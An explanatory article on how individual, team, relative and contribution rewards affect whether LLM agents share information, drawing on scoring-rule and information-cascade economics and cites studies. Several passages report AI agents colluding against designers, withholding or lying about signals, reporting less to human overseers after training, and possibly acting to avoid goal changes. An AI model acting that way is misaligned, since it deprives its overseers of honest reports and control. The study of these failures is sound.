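# Individual and team rewards for information sharing among AI agents

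## What does it mean to reward AI agents individually or as a team?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while working on the same task. Most of these agents are now large language models, the programs behind chatbots, each with its own instructions and view of the problem. Developers build such groups partly for speed and partly because evidence is often scattered. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) gives the example of a computer failure in which one agent watches network logs, another hardware sensors and a third software errors, so none of them can find the cause alone.

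Whoever builds a group of AI agents has to decide whether to reward each agent for its own answer or for the group's answer. That choice may affect what the agents tell one another. Economists and psychologists were asking the same question about people long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### A task that no agent can solve alone

Psychologists study scattered evidence with a task called the hidden profile. The evidence everyone shares favours a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling its private information, meaning evidence that only one member holds. In the example below, three AI agents choose between options A and B, and every fact carries equal weight. The counts of facts come from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), which uses them for three people comparing two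 candidates.

| Facts | Shared by all | Agent 1 only | Agent 2 only | Agent 3 only | In any one agent's view | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Against A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| For B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Against B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Agent 1 sees two points for A and three against, a balance of −1. It sees three points for B and two against, a balance of +1, so it picks B. Agents 2 and 3 hold different facts in the same proportions and also pick B, so without discussion the agents vote three to nothing for B. When all the facts are pooled, A has a balance of +3 and B has −3. Every private fact in the table favours A, but each agent has only four private facts to weigh against six shared ones that favour B.

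The group doesn't need agents to share every private fact. B leads by two in a single agent's view, and each private fact from a colleague narrows the gap by one. Two facts produce a tie, and a third puts A ahead.

Li and colleagues define a hidden profile task formally. Each agent *i* starts with *I*ᵢ = *I*ₛ ∪ *U*ᵢ, where *I*ₛ is the set of facts all agents share and *U*ᵢ is the agent's private facts. The task is a hidden profile if at least one agent chooses wrongly from its own *I*ᵢ, but discussing the union of all the *I*ᵢ leads to the right choice. For the tasks they generated automatically, they applied a stricter test, in which agents had to be right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own *I*ᵢ. When a group fails one of these tasks, the difficulty of the problem is therefore unlikely to be the reason. Groups of people and groups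 of language models both often fail hidden profile tasks.

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds its tasks from legal, financial, medical and software documents, and selects the key facts so that each is necessary and all of them together are sufficient. One silent agent can make that team fail, whereas in the table one silent agent changes nothing as long as the other two talk. The measured effect of silence therefore depends a good deal on how the experimenter distributed the facts.

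### Four kinds of reward

An individual accuracy reward depends only on whether the agent's own answer is right. A relative reward depends on whether the agent does better than the other agents. A team reward gives every member the same reward for the group's result. A contribution reward depends on how much an agent's message or action improved the group's result.

To put numbers on these, let a right answer earn one point under individual accuracy pay. Let the relative reward be a single point, split among the agents that are right. The team reward pays everyone one point if the majority answer is right, and the contribution reward pays an agent one point if the majority would have been wrong without its message. The payments to agents 1, 2 and 3 are then:

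| Reward | Nobody shares | Only agent 1 shares | Everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Relative | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Team | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Contribution | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The four differ in the middle column. Agent 1 sends its four facts to the other two agents, who now see four points in favor of A and three in favor of B, and switch to A. They send nothing back, so agent 1 still answers B. Rewarding individual accuracy gives agent 1 nothing, even though it was the only agent that helped. Rewarding the team treats all three agents the same, and rewarding contribution gives agent 1 the full one-point reward.

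The bottom right corner contains zeros because, when everyone shares, the group would still reach A if any one message were removed, so no message earns credit. A finer measure would avoid this, for instance one that based rewards on the margin by which the evidence favours A. Real designs can be finer still. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes separate rewards for sharing, for requesting and for the agent's private answer, and ties each to the part of the response that earned it.

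Rewards often combine individual and team components. Li and colleagues paid each human participant $1 for a correct final answer and another $1 if the whole group was right. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) examines a hand-picked pool of 84 works on training groups of language models and counts 15 with hybrid rewards, 10 with shared rewards and 4 with purely individual rewards.

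### Four ways for the group to fail

An agent withholds information when it does not pass on private information that would help another agent. An observer can detect this by requesting a specific fact and checking whether the holder sends it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, do roughly this with ten copies of a model that need one another's facts. They measure the share of requests that get a truthful answer. In one condition, their software sends every request automatically, so a low share cannot be due to agents forgetting to ask. The definition applies whatever the agent's motive. For example, Li and colleagues do not tell their agents that the facts differ between agents, and an agent that stays quiet because it assumes the others already know its facts is still withholding.

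Herding, which means following others' answers instead of revealing or using one's own evidence, is harder to spot because it resembles honest persuasion. *Herd Behavior* (2025) reports how often agents change their answers after seeing their peers' answers. But such a change can be sensible, because agents 2 and 3 ought to change their answers when they receive agent 1's facts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a sharper test in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. They collect each agent's public answer, then ask it the same question separately and assure it that nobody will see the reply. A gap between the two answers shows that the agent is repeating the majority view against its own judgement. They call this "withholding" dissent, but it counts as herding here because the agent hides an opinion, not a fact. The test misses agents whose private answer has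 changed along with the public one, so the observer should also check whether any new evidence arrived before the change.

Free-riding is leaving the work to others while receiving the same team reward. The table doesn't include it because agents give up nothing to obtain the facts. In the game of *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an agent either keeps an immediate reward or gives it up to uncover a hidden safety fact that another agent needs. A log of each agent's searches distinguishes a free-rider, which never looked for the fact, from a withholder, which has it but doesn't share it. Without such a log, one can estimate how the group would have done had the agent acted differently. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) recommends this comparison to counter free-riding, but warns that the naive version takes too much computation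 when models write long texts.

Collusion is agents coordinating to raise their rewards against the purpose of whoever set the rewards. Herding needs no coordination, so an observer looks for signs of it in the messages and for damage in the results. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure the damage as a drop in the objective the designer intended. If *F* is that objective, a coalition is collusive to degree Δ when

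*F*(normal operation) − *F*(with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ.

They also have a language model read the conversations. They need both kinds of evidence because a drop in *F* could come from incompetence rather than collusion, and some of their agents wrote plans to collude but then often acted as they should.

### Three settings

How much these failures matter depends on what the agents are for. When agents work together to give their user one result, a team reward is the obvious default. Park and colleagues, for example, score the whole team from 0 to 1 on only its final decision. Multi-agent debate also belongs here, despite its name, because the models exchange answers and arguments before settling on a final answer as a group.

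In a debate, AI agents usually defend opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a model, decides after hearing them. Each debater is typically rewarded for doing better than the other, in the hope that each will expose what the other leaves out. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), cites debate as a proposal for giving AI agents an incentive to be honest, and raises the question of which assumptions would make it fail.

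In the remaining setting, one agent does the work and another inspects it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) treats this as a game between a solver and an auditor. The main worry is collusion, because an auditor that gains whenever the solver gains has a reason to pass bad work. Zhang also uses "collusion" for a checking model that drifts together with a model of the same family until its verdicts carry no information. This requires no coordination, so it is a borderline case under the definition used here.

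### Training rewards and promised payoffs

"Reward" has two meanings in this research, and experiments on one do not settle questions about the other.

In reinforcement learning, agents attempt a task, a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make whatever preceded a high score more likely. This works even if nobody tells the model about the reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, November 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run organisations of up to nine agents on one collective score, without estimating what each agent had contributed. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Reporting to human overseers fell in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because training never rewarded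 such reports, though their experiments do not isolate the cause. *s$^3$* (November 2026) similarly gives the team's credit to all messages, moves and private reasoning, and bases that credit on how the team did compared with other teams on the same problem.

How credit is divided in training can affect whether agents help each other at all. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated kitchen where one chef can reach the ingredients and has to supply the other. The experimenters kept the team's total reward the same but gave credit for each intermediate step only to the chef who performed it. The first chef stopped supplying ingredients, and the team's return fell to 0.4.

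The other kind of reward is a sentence in a prompt. A sample task from Li and colleagues offers the reader $1 for the correct choice and another $1 if everyone gets it right. The human participants earned that money, but a model that reads the same words receives nothing and its weights don't change, so any effect must come from dispositions it acquired in earlier training.

Rewards sometimes have no detectable effect on AI agents. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, payment for correct answers on eight tasks, such as adding numbers and filling in small sudokus. The offer made no detectable difference to accuracy. The models worked alone, so the result does not show that they ignore payoffs when deciding what to tell others. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) comes closer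 to testing this, with a four-player game about environmental policy. When the prompt gave the models personas such as an industrialist or an activist, they almost never reached the outcome that individual payoffs favoured, even when they could see the full payoff table. Without personas, and with the table, two Qwen models reached it in 65–90% of cases, while a Llama and a Mistral model still did not. All four were small open models, so they are a weak guide to the leading systems of late 2026.

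Training agents on a payoff may therefore change their behavior even if promising them the same payoff in a prompt does not. Training results also don't reliably show how agents will respond to a promised payoff, since a trained habit may persist when a new prompt describes different stakes. Paid human volunteers differ from both cases because they receive money and nobody changes their preferences afterwards. UK AISI similarly notes that, unlike the agents in most economic models, an AI can have its goals changed in response to what it does, and an AI that knows this may act to avoid the change.

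When all agents run on the same weights, as in *Avalon-M1*, rewarding one agent for its own answer also changes the others. The economist's picture of separate parties with separate interests therefore describes these agents poorly.

### The claim to be tested

People usually expect individual rewards to make agents withhold information, and shared rewards to make them herd or collude. Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013), in *The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy*, recount a well-known human precedent for withholding. According to the common diagnosis of the September 11 attacks, the FBI and the CIA kept leads to themselves because only one agency could expect the reward for stopping a threat. The United States reorganised 22 agencies partly because of that diagnosis, but Berg and colleagues describe the research behind it as "surprisingly scant".

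But the two agencies in that story faced a relative reward. Under individual accuracy pay, agent 1 in the worked example earns the same whether it sends its facts or keeps them. If agents withhold facts under that kind of pay, either sharing has some other disadvantage for them or the pay is not the reason. The second half of the claim is also incomplete, because a team reward pays each member more when the group gets the answer right, which gives no member an obvious motive to repeat a wrong answer.

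## When does an agent gain by keeping information to itself?

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are each answering a question. Alice has a clue that would raise Bob's chance of answering correctly from 0.5 to 0.8, and sharing it would not affect her own chance. If Alice is rewarded only for her own accuracy, sharing the clue leaves her expected reward unchanged. If her reward is her own accuracy minus Bob's, sharing lowers it by 0.3 on average. If both agents receive the average of their two accuracies, sharing raises her expected reward by 0.15.

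One formula covers all of these cases. Let Alice's pay be her own accuracy plus a weight *w* times Bob's. If the clue raises Bob's accuracy by *g* and the message costs Alice *c*, sharing pays when

*w* × *g* > *c*.

Under individual accuracy pay, *w* is 0, so Alice is indifferent to sending the clue if messages are free and does better to stay silent if they cost anything. Under "own minus other's", *w* is −1, so she does better to stay silent even when messages are free. The team average is equivalent to setting *w* to 1 and halving all accuracy pay, so she gains by sending the clue when *g*/2 exceeds *c*.

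An agent rewarded only for accuracy is therefore indifferent to sharing, while an agent in competition withholds information. To send a message, a language model might give up a turn that it could have spent on its own answer. A small bonus should be enough to get an indifferent agent to share, since it only has to exceed *c*, the value of what the agent gives up by sending a message. Experimenters have tried small sharing bonuses on language models.

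The same arithmetic shows a weakness of team rewards. In a team of ten whose members all receive the average accuracy, a clue that improves one colleague's accuracy by 0.3 raises the sender's reward by only 0.03. If sending the clue takes 0.04 off the sender's reward, the sender does better to keep it, even though the group as a whole would gain far more than 0.04 from sharing.

The formula doesn't include Bob's response. If he shares a fact in return, Alice's accuracy rises too, so rewarding individual accuracy does reward the exchange. But agent 1 in the earlier example earned nothing by sharing when it got nothing back, so individual rewards support sharing only among agents that expect information in return.

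### Paying for stated probabilities

A reward for right answers doesn't depend on whether the agent was 55% or 99% sure. Anyone combining several answers would want to know how sure each agent is, but giving larger rewards for higher stated confidence doesn't reveal this. Suppose an agent believes that an event has a probability of 0.7, and its reward is its stated probability *q* if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it doesn't. Its expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which grows with *q*, so the agent does best by claiming to be certain.

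A proper scoring rule is a payment for a stated probability that is highest in expectation when the probability is the forecaster's true belief. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s, according to Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. The quadratic rule pays 1 − (*x* − *q*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster with true belief *p*, the expected payment is

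1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*².

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the payment is highest when *q* equals *p*. An agent with a belief of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average if it reports that belief honestly and 0.70 if it claims certainty.

The logarithmic rule sets the forecaster's reward to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, measured in bits when the base is 2. A forecast of 0.5 scores −1 bit either way, a correct forecast made with certainty scores 0, and a forecast that gave the actual outcome zero probability scores negative infinity.

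These rules make an agent honest with whoever rewards it, but they don't make it share information with its colleagues, because an agent that receives only its own score still has a *w* of 0.

### Contests with a single prize

Witkowski and colleagues point out that most real forecasting settings are competitions in which only the best scores win anything, which undermines the scoring rule's incentive to report honestly. In their example, one forecaster believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening and another believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. If she instead reports something above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has a 0.8 chance.

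The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data science platform Kaggle, described modelling competitors' likely entries, then searching for the entry with the best chance of a prize. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the most accurate forecaster cannot win. The event's true probability is 0.5 and the forecasts are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, so either 0.9 or 0.1 will always be closer to the outcome than 0.5.

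*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a forecaster can gain by misreporting her beliefs even in a long contest, where organisers commonly believe that luck evens out and honesty is the best policy. In its example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while her rivals know nothing and believe 0.5 each time. The expert is far ahead on expected score, so she protects her lead by moving her forecasts towards theirs, which lowers her average score but also its variance. If every true probability is 0.9, there are at least 32 events and her rivals are roughly honest, reporting 0.7 throughout gives her a better chance of winning than staying within about 0.04 of her beliefs. A forecaster who is behind has the opposite incentive and exaggerates. The paper also finds that two contestants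 will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other and both have a real chance of winning. A long contest tends to remove these conditions, since it separates the good forecaster from the bad one.

Better arithmetic for picking the winner can't fully solve this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do just as well as the truth. Their remedy is a lottery in which each of *n* forecasters wins with probability

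1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where scores lie between 0 and 1. In the example above, with the quadratic rule, the forecaster who believes 0.8 gives herself a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 0.8, and 49.4% if she says 0.95. The gain from honesty is small but it is there. The lottery also removes the need to know how forecasters feel about risk, since anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of it.

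With several independent events, the organiser runs a lottery for each and gives the prize to whoever wins the most, but the contest has to be long. Under the original analysis, a contest with 100 forecasters and a tolerance of 0.1 in accuracy needed something like a million events. Frongillo and colleagues reduced the number of events this lottery needs for *n* forecasters from roughly *n*² log *n* to *n* log *n*. They also found a method that needs only about log *n* events if the organiser accepts nearly honest forecasts.

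None of this makes contestants share information with each other. The lottery formula contains "own score minus the others' average", which is a negative *w*. With two contestants, a clue that raises the rival's expected score by 0.1 lowers the sender's chance of winning by 0.05. The contestant therefore has an incentive to withhold clues from the rival, even while telling the organiser the truth.

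### Paying for improvements

In 2003 the economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule, which pays forecasters in a way that encourages them to make their information public. Agents take turns changing a single public forecast. An agent that moves the forecast from *p*′ to *p* receives the score of *p* minus the score of *p*′ once the outcome is known. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, one agent moves it to 0.8, and a second then moves it to 0.9. If the event happens, the logarithmic rule pays them 0.68 and 0.17 bits. If it doesn't, they lose 1.32 bits and 1 bit. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the last forecast and the first.

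This is a contribution reward, so an agent that repeats the current forecast earns nothing. An agent that speaks only once does best by stating its true belief, because the previous score is already fixed. But an agent that can speak twice may gain by keeping information to itself.

*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) gives an example in which an expert receives a signal on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public receives one on Monday. Each signal is equally likely to be above or below the true value *x*, always by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees both a high and a low signal can average them to learn *x* exactly. If the expert reports honestly on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that the public works out *x* on Monday and the expert has nothing to add. If the expert stays silent, there is a 75% chance that the expert can announce *x* on Tuesday, because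 all three signals match only a quarter of the time. The expert therefore expects to earn more by staying silent, even though the payment rule is proper.

In the general version, Alice speaks first, Bob second and Alice again at the end. If all the information comes out by the last turn, the total expected pay is fixed, so whatever Bob earns comes out of Alice's share. Ban proves that Alice's best first move is the one that minimises Bob's expected reward. The rule pays for contributions, but in effect it is a relative reward, with *w* again at −1. Whether this makes Alice hide anything depends on how her information combines with Bob's.

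### When to speak early and when to wait

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) applies the terms "substitutes" and "complements", from the economics of goods, to information. Pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. For a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain depends on how close they are.

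The logarithmic rule makes this exact. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove that an agent who reveals a signal *X* about an outcome *W*, when the public already knows the history *H*, earns on average

*I*(*X*; *W* | *H*).

This quantity is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits of uncertainty about *W* that *X* removes for someone who knows *H*. So Alice, who has signal *A*, compares a reward of *I*(*A*; *W*) for speaking before Bob with a reward of *I*(*A*; *W* | *B*) for speaking after him. The first is larger when their signals are substitutes, and the second is larger when they are complements.

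In two simple cases, the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the public forecast starts at 0.5. In the first case, Alice and Bob both know the outcome. Whoever speaks first moves the forecast to certainty and earns log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit, leaving nothing for the other. In the second case, each holds a random bit, and the outcome is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. One bit alone gives no information about the outcome, so the first agent to reveal a bit leaves the forecast at 0.5 and earns 0. The other agent then knows both bits and earns 1 bit by moving the forecast to certainty.

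| Information | Alice reveals on her first turn | Alice waits for her second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one signal (substitutes) | Alice 1, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 1 |
| Two bits whose XOR is the outcome (complements) | Alice 0, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 0 |

The result in the first row also holds when the shared signal is imperfect. If the signal were right only 80% of the time, the first speaker would earn about 0.28 bits on average and the second would still earn nothing.

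Kong and Schoenebeck treat signals as substitutes when they are independent given the outcome, and as complements when they are independent without that condition. They show that revealing everything immediately is an equilibrium for substitutes, and revealing everything as late as possible is one for complements. In either case, Alice can't do better by splitting her signal between her two turns. Chen and Waggoner prove a stronger result that covers any strictly proper scoring rule, any number of traders and any order of turns. Under strict versions of the two conditions, it also covers every equilibrium of a standard type. As a converse, they prove that if the information falls short of their strongest form of substitutes, then for some order of turns, no equilibrium of this type has everyone revealing immediately.

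The XOR row also assumes that Bob announces his bit as well as his forecast. His honest forecast is 0.5 whichever bit he holds, so Alice learns nothing from the forecast alone. Without the announcement, both would keep agreeing on 0.5, although together they know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus and prove that it can't happen with substitutes. With substitutes, if each of *n* agents has at most ε bits left to add, the group is missing at most *n*ε bits. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a group has pooled its information if the signals are substitutes, but worthless in the XOR case. Chen and Waggoner avoid the problem by requiring that different signals always lead to different forecasts, which excludes the exact XOR.

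Whether facts are substitutes also depends on what the reward measures. In the three-agent hidden profile, an agent needs three extra facts before the right option pulls ahead. Under a reward for right answers, the first of these facts is worth nothing by itself, so the facts behave like complements at the start and the agent has a reason to wait. Under the logarithmic rule, which rewards probabilities, each fact shifts the probability and earns something immediately. If the facts are also independent given the right answer, they are substitutes and an agent should reveal them early.

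Chen and Waggoner asked whether a designer can always find a payment rule that turns a given set of signals into substitutes, and their answer is largely negative. Real information also often combines substitutes and complements. In one of their examples, each agent holds a copy of one fact and half of an XOR puzzle, so an agent would like to announce the fact at once and hold back its half of the puzzle.

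Whether an agent gains by withholding information also depends on the scoring rule. Ban considers two agents whose signals follow normal distributions. Under the logarithmic rule, prompt honesty is Alice's best policy when the errors in the signals are only weakly correlated, but it may not be when they are strongly correlated. If the two agents are equally accurate and have no informative common starting point, it is her best policy at any correlation of −½ or above. Under the quadratic rule, prompt honesty is never her best policy when she has two turns.

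Ban then compares some fixes. Giving everyone the score of the final forecast, a team reward, makes all the experts honest. But it gives them no reason to hurry, and it also rewards people who know nothing and simply repeat the current forecast. Giving each expert only the lowest of their scores discourages second forecasts, but experts then have to guess the best moment for their single forecast and may never report signals that arrive later. Ban prefers to multiply scores by a factor that shrinks over time, so that experts lose more by waiting than they gain. With normal signals, this makes experts report honestly and promptly under either rule, provided the discount is steep enough and their errors aren't perfectly correlated.

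### Where language models depart from the theory

These results assume that agents know how the information is distributed and draw correct conclusions from one another's forecasts. They also assume that agents are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average pay. Kong and Schoenebeck also assume that an agent may hide information but not lie. Chen and Waggoner allow any strategy, but in their equilibria the other traders know that strategy and can adjust for it. Each trader also acts alone, so the results don't cover traders who manipulate the scoring rule together.

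Agents working on real tasks often don't know how information is distributed among them, and neither did the agents in Li and colleagues' study. An agent then can't tell whether its fact duplicates what another agent has or complements it. Ban describes a similar problem for people, who may both rely on the same article without either knowing that the other has read it. Language models are trained on much of the same text. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents, mostly copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, traded under a logarithmic market scoring rule. They were all right or all wrong on the same question much more often than independent forecasters would be, so a proof that assumes independent errors doesn't apply to them. Correlated errors don't necessarily favour withholding, though. In Ban's calculation, agents that are about equally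 accurate and have positively correlated errors, as copies of one model do, still do best to speak promptly.

Even a full description of the information may not be enough for traders to reach the right forecast. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, told groups of three models exactly who knew what, gave each model its private signals, and let them trade under the logarithmic rule. In the easiest version, each trader sees one of three yes-or-no signals, and the event happens if at least two are "yes". A first trader who sees "yes" should move the forecast to 0.75. If the second trader also sees "yes", it can infer the first signal from that price and move the forecast to 1. In the hardest version, each trader sees two signals, the event happens only if exactly two are "yes", and the third trader has to infer something from the second leaving the forecast unchanged.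 In theory, fully rational traders would bring the forecast to the truth in every version.

In January 2026 Galanis ran 1,772 such markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The typical market gave the right outcome a probability of almost 1 in the two easiest versions, about 0.75 in the third and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than chance. In April Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the leading models. They did clearly better in the three easier versions, but in the hardest only 17% of their markets ended close to the truth, compared with 19% in January. The share of the hardest markets that was confidently wrong fell from 30% to 10%, and two thirds of those run in April ended near 0.5. Newer models may do better, but forecasts were an unreliable way for the models of early 2026 to pass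 on information that took several steps to decode.

Whether an AI trader is risk-neutral depends partly on its prompt. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes markets in which each GPT-5.2 trader received a risk profile. In the pilot, traders with a low tolerance for risk rarely took part and put most or all of their money elsewhere, so the experimenters removed them. A trader that stays out of the market adds none of its information to the forecast.

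Galanis's markets also show when models share information with one another. In half of the designs, traders could post public comments as well as keep private notes. The notes averaged 83.5 words and the comments 40, which Galanis counts as information hoarding. This is weak evidence, since a short comment can still reveal the signal. Better evidence comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which Galanis had judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, avoided it or stated the opposite. Concealment was greatest in the first round. In three of the four versions the signals are independent, which makes them complements by Kong and Schoenebeck's definition, so a calculating trader would withhold its signal early on.

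A calculating trader would then reveal its signal on its last turn, when doing so can no longer reduce its pay. The first and second traders did not become noticeably more open on their last turns. Markets could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and traders revealed more in those rounds. This happened in round 6 even when the market had nine rounds and the trader had another turn left. The third trader always acted in those rounds, so the increase could come from its place in the order rather than the round number, but either way the models weren't planning around their own last turn. Instructing them to maximise their pay over all rounds instead of the current one made no clear difference to how much they concealed. They withheld or lied about their signals more often when they were told the results of earlier markets, which included the finding that comments had not affected accuracy.

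## Which rewards make agents follow the crowd?

Agents rewarded only for their own accuracy can follow the crowd, even when they have no reason to hide anything. If an agent announces only its answer, others learn about its evidence only if that evidence affected the answer. When earlier answers are persuasive enough, the agent repeats them regardless of its own evidence, and later agents learn nothing new from it. Economists call this an information cascade and have modelled it since 1992.

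### Two matching answers are enough

The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012), a blog post, describes the standard laboratory version. An urn holds three marbles, equally likely to be two red and one blue or two blue and one red. Agents take turns to draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back and announce which colour they think is in the majority. A drawn marble is the majority colour two times in three. Each agent hears all the earlier guesses and earns a point if its own guess is right. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with its own marble.

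Each blue marble doubles the odds that the urn is mostly blue, and each red marble halves them. Suppose agent 1 draws blue and says "blue". If agent 2 also draws blue, the odds are 4 to 1 and it says "blue" too. If it had drawn red, the odds would have been even and it would have said "red", so its answer reveals which marble it drew.

Agent 3 draws red. It now knows of two blue marbles and one red, which leaves the odds at 2 to 1 for blue, so it says "blue". It would also have said "blue" if it had drawn blue, so agent 4 learns nothing from its answer. Agent 4 therefore knows only of the same two blue marbles plus its own, and it says "blue" whatever it draws, as does every agent after it. If the urn is mostly red, two unlucky draws have led the whole group to the wrong answer.

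A cascade starts whenever one answer leads by two. If agents 1 and 2 disagree, their marbles cancel out, and agents 3 and 4 are in the same position as the first pair. Each such pair is right together with probability 4/9, wrong together with probability 1/9 and split with probability 4/9. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, and in a very large group the majority is right 80% of the time. Acharya, Park and Zaidman (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and Information Aggregation*, give the general formula for signals that are right with probability *p*:

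*p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²].

With five agents, the majority is right if the first pair agrees on the right answer, if the first pair splits and the second pair agrees on the right answer, or if both pairs split and agent 5 draws the right colour:

4/9 + (4/9)(4/9) + (4/9)(4/9)(2/3) = 188/243.

If all five agents had answered from their own marbles alone, the majority would have been right whenever at least three of the five draws were right. The probabilities of exactly three, four and five right draws are 80/243, 80/243 and 32/243, so the majority would have been right with probability 192/243. The difference is tiny for five agents but grows with the size of the group.

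| Number of agents | Majority right, agents hear earlier answers | Majority right, agents answer independently |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.790 |
| 25 | 0.800 | 0.958 |
| Very large | 0.8 | approaches 1 |

The last column requires independent errors, so copies of one language model would gain less from independent voting than the table suggests.

Hearing earlier answers makes individual agents more accurate. In the group of five, their average accuracy is about 0.72, compared with 0.67 if they answer alone, and in a very large group it approaches 0.8. Rewarding individual accuracy therefore achieves its aim. But anyone who later counts the answers and treats twenty-five matching ones as twenty-five pieces of evidence will overestimate how much evidence there is.

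The cascade also depends on how little information each answer contains. A reader of the blog post commented that there would be no cascade if everyone could see all the marbles. An agent that can write whole sentences could get the same effect by saying that it drew red but is guessing blue. Under an individual accuracy reward, this would take only the effort of writing the message. Agents that report their evidence along with their conclusions can avoid cascades if whoever makes the final decision counts the evidence and not the conclusions.

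### People copy less than the theory predicts

People paid for their own accuracy form cascades in the laboratory, but less reliably than the model's agents. *Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007) reviews 12 earlier experiments, in which the share of people in a cascade who went against their own signal was typically between two thirds and nine tenths. In the paper's own internet experiment, with groups of 20 and signals about as accurate as the marbles, the share was 45%. It rose only to 59% when participants in smaller groups could see all the earlier signals as well as the choices. Among McKinsey consultants, who had slightly less accurate signals, the share was 16%.

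This stubbornness can help a group. Acharya and colleagues model agents that want their own signal to be right. Each agent's belief is a weighted average of certainty that its signal is right and the probability that the evidence supports. If the weight on certainty is 0.3, an agent 3 that holds a red marble after two "blue" answers should give red a probability of 1/3, but its biased belief is 0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.53, so it says "red". A cascade now needs a lead of three, and it is right with probability 8/9 instead of 4/5. Agents who resist the crowd are wrong more often, but later agents benefit from the signals they reveal.

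With a weight of ½ or more, no agent ever copies another, and each is right only two times in three. Acharya and colleagues count this as the worst outcome because they measure how many individuals choose well, but it is the best outcome for someone who takes a majority vote of the agents' choices.

### Paying for the majority's accuracy

In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) compared three kinds of pay for the same task. People received private signals and announced their decisions in a random order.

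| Each person's pay depended on | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether their own answer was right | Cascades, as in earlier experiments |
| Whether the majority's answer was right | Far fewer cascades |
| Mostly whether they matched the majority, and less on being right | Substantial cascades |

Drehmann and colleagues report that people paid individually, in groups of ten, went against their own signal 77% of the time when they were in a cascade. A team reward made people copy less, contrary to the usual expectation that shared rewards produce herding. A third kind of reward, for agreement rather than for the team's accuracy, is closer to what people fear from groups. An AI checker rewarded for agreeing with other checkers would be an example.

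The urn shows why pay for the majority's accuracy gives early speakers a reason to reveal their signals. Agents 1 and 2 have said "blue", agent 3 has drawn red, and two agents are still to come. If agent 3 says "blue", blue already has three votes out of five, so the group is right with probability 2/3. If it says "red" and the last two agents answer from their own marbles, red can still win if both of them draw red. The group is then right with probability

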